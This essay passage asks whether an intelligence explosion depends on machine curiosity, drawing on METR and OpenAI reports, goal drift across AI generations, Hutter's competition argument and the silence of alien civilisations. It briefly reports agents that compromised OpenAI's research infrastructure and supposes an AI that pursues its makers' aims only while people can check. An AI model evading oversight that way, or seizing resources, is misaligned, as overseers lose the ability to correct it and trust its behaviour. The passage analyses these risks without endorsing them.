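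Some evidence suggests that this is already speeding up AI research as a whole. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

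Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three stages. More capable models do more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but still far from inevitable, because the computing power needed for experiments could run short. None of these stages depends on what the models want, so the feedback can operate without curiosity as long as people keep assigning the work.

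So far, people also choose the direction of the work. OpenAI says in its September report that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Models seem to be weaker at this kind of judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because reinforcement learning is harder to use where success takes a long time to confirm, as it does in choosing a new research direction.

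The results could reflect the models' lack of skill as easily as a lack of curiosity. A keen amateur inventor, for example, can fill notebooks with ideas for perpetual motion machines. If developers added a curiosity drive to improve a model's judgement, an intelligence explosion that began without curious machines might still produce them.

For now, the reluctance that Chalmers describes would have to come mainly from people, and there are signs of it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown and safety rules. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

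In August OpenAI put extra restrictions on its model Astra, which might have had dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power OpenAI gave to models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, but increases for other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Reluctance about one model may therefore do little to slow research in general, because researchers find other uses for the chips.

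### When people stop choosing the aims

Companies can supply the motive for building better AI only while they are in charge. Once AI systems that do research also decide what to work on, one might keep trying to build better AI because it has come to want that. Another might do so only because people can still check, and turn to something else when they no longer can. The two would look the same while people are checking.

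Suppose each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on its aims unchanged. The original aim then has about a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 generations. But most of the aims that replaced it would probably also give a machine a reason to become more intelligent. If one change in ten produced an aim as modest as Marvin's, the chance of stalling would be 0.5 percent per generation, and the machines would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through all 20 generations without stalling.

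The exact numbers are arbitrary, but an intelligence explosion could easily outlast the purpose people started it for. It could also continue even if one line of machines stalled, as long as a rival company had another. A love of discovery therefore seems to matter much less for whether an explosion happens than for what the machines do afterwards.

### What comes afterwards

Many enthusiasts imagine a future in which superintelligent minds devote themselves to science and art. Chalmers describes how people who value scientific progress could build machines that value it too, and how those machines would naturally build successors that also value it, and so on. But the value would have to survive every step. Judging by the 36 percent in the example above, that seems hard unless machines become much better at preserving their goals than people are at instilling them.

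In a different future, the superintelligence is like the cheesecake eater and explores only until it has found what it needs. This is most likely if one machine wins control and wants something it can eventually get right.

Hutter thinks the outcome may depend less on what the machines want at first than on how they compete. He imagines a society of many artificial agents that compete for limited computing power. Those that want to acquire resources will tend to get more of them than agents that want other things. Before long, the acquirers will have spread and nearly all the others will have died out. The acquirers will be hostile to one another except where peace is in their interest, much as countries have partly replaced war with trade.

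A small difference in growth rates is enough for acquirers to overtake curious agents. Suppose curious agents start with 99 percent of all resources and spend some of their income on questions of no practical use, so their holdings grow by 8 percent a year. Acquirers start with 1 percent, reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent a year. After about 250 years the acquirers own half of everything, and after 500 years they own 99 percent, without any agent changing its mind.

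A patient curious agent could avoid this fate by reinvesting everything, as the acquirers do, and saving its questions for later. Competition selects for behaviour, so an agent that acts like an acquirer will do as well as one, whatever its final goals. But it has to wait until its rivals are no longer a threat. If that never happens, it will never get to its questions, and its love of knowledge will make no difference.

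Competition doesn't end discovery either, because rivals need better algorithms and chips. Hutter expects the pressure to make agents more and more intelligent. Competition may even favour a drive to explore, as it apparently did in monkeys, though Hutter leaves open whether an agent like AIXI would need an extra reward for curiosity. But competition selects against inquiry that never helps with anything else, such as a long study of a galaxy too far away to reach.

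Hutter allows for two exceptions, a world with a single mind and a society so tightly controlled that it behaves like one. Neither has to reward the greediest member. But he suspects that a society made up entirely of conformists might be possible only if it severely limited its members' creativity. A civilisation of inquiry with many members would therefore need enough control to stop the acquirers from taking over, but not so much that nobody had new ideas.

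The four views about curiosity lead to different expectations at both stages:

| View | During the explosion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Machines become keener on discovery as they become more able, so Boyden's stall is unlikely | A civilisation of inquiry, unless competition leaves no time for it |
| Instrumental | Machines improve themselves for as long as this serves their goals | Research continues until it stops being useful |
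| Training | Some machines carry on and others stall, depending on what they learned to want | Curiosity lasts if the machines that end up in control were trained into it and keep it |
| Minority | The push comes from the unusual people who run AI companies, or from other goals | Machines love science only if they inherit that taste from their makers |

All four views allow for a lot of research during the explosion, so their predictions would differ only once further research had stopped being useful. On Hutter's argument, that could take a very long time, because an agent with rivals always has something useful to find out.

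### Whether knowledge could run out

Even a civilisation of inquiry might end if it learned everything. Hutter describes one case in which part of science would end at once. If artificial minds live in a simulated world, have no contact with the outside and know the program that runs their world, they already have their theory of everything. He still expects them to have new inventions, fashions, interests and art.

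Knowing the laws of a world is different from knowing what follows from them. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody has worked out perfect play. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of Go, whose rules are simpler. The gap is even wider in mathematics, where the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list settles every question about whole numbers.

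Whether knowledge runs out therefore depends on what an agent counts as knowledge. Orseau's information-seeking agent would have nothing left to learn once it knew the laws of its environment. A machine that wanted to play Go perfectly would still have work to do after the stars had burned out. Schmidhuber's agent would continue as long as it kept finding shorter descriptions of what it had seen.

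A superintelligence could run out of interesting truths to discover. There are infinitely many facts like 7,482 + 9,316 = 16,798, but hardly anyone wants to collect them. If deep theorems became ever rarer, a machine might spend a billion years on sums between exciting discoveries. Creative work has a similar problem. Hutter points out that a library of every possible book would contain no information, since a reader would learn nothing from finding any particular book in it. A civilisation that set out to write everything would get no closer to having good books unless it also chose among them.

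Memory also puts a physical limit on the pursuit of knowledge. A machine with 10 bits of memory can be in only 1,024 states. If it follows fixed rules and nothing reaches it from outside, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. Each extra bit doubles the limit, so a superintelligence with a galaxy's worth of memory could go on for an extremely long time before it had to repeat a thought. But if its memory can't grow forever, it will eventually have to forget something to learn anything new.

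### The silence of the sky

If intelligence led to endless curiosity, we might expect older civilisations to have come looking for us, but nobody has found any sign of them. Boyden suggests, half in jest, that beings on the verge of interstellar travel may realise that the galaxies will boil away in 10¹⁹ years and decide to stay at home and watch TV, which would be his fixed point at the scale of a civilisation.

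Curious civilisations might also stay at home because they prefer to explore virtual worlds. Hutter observes that people used to explore outward but now spend more and more time in virtual worlds, which they can design as they like and which are much cheaper to reach than space. Such a civilisation could make many discoveries and still be hard to recognise from Earth. If it compressed its messages as far as possible, they would look like random noise to us.

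Either explanation has to apply to almost every civilisation. If there were 100 advanced civilisations and each had a 90 percent chance of staying at home, the chance that all of them stayed would be about 1 in 38,000. Hutter's selection argument makes it harder to believe that they all stayed, because a civilisation with even a few acquirers should spread, perhaps at close to the speed of light. The silence is therefore at least as puzzling for people who expect greedy superintelligences as for those who expect curious ones.

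In his reply to critics, Chalmers discusses a suggestion by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that intelligence could be extraordinarily difficult to evolve and have evolved only a few times in the universe. If so, we see no signs of alien intelligence because almost none exists, and we can't learn from the lack of signs what very intelligent beings want.
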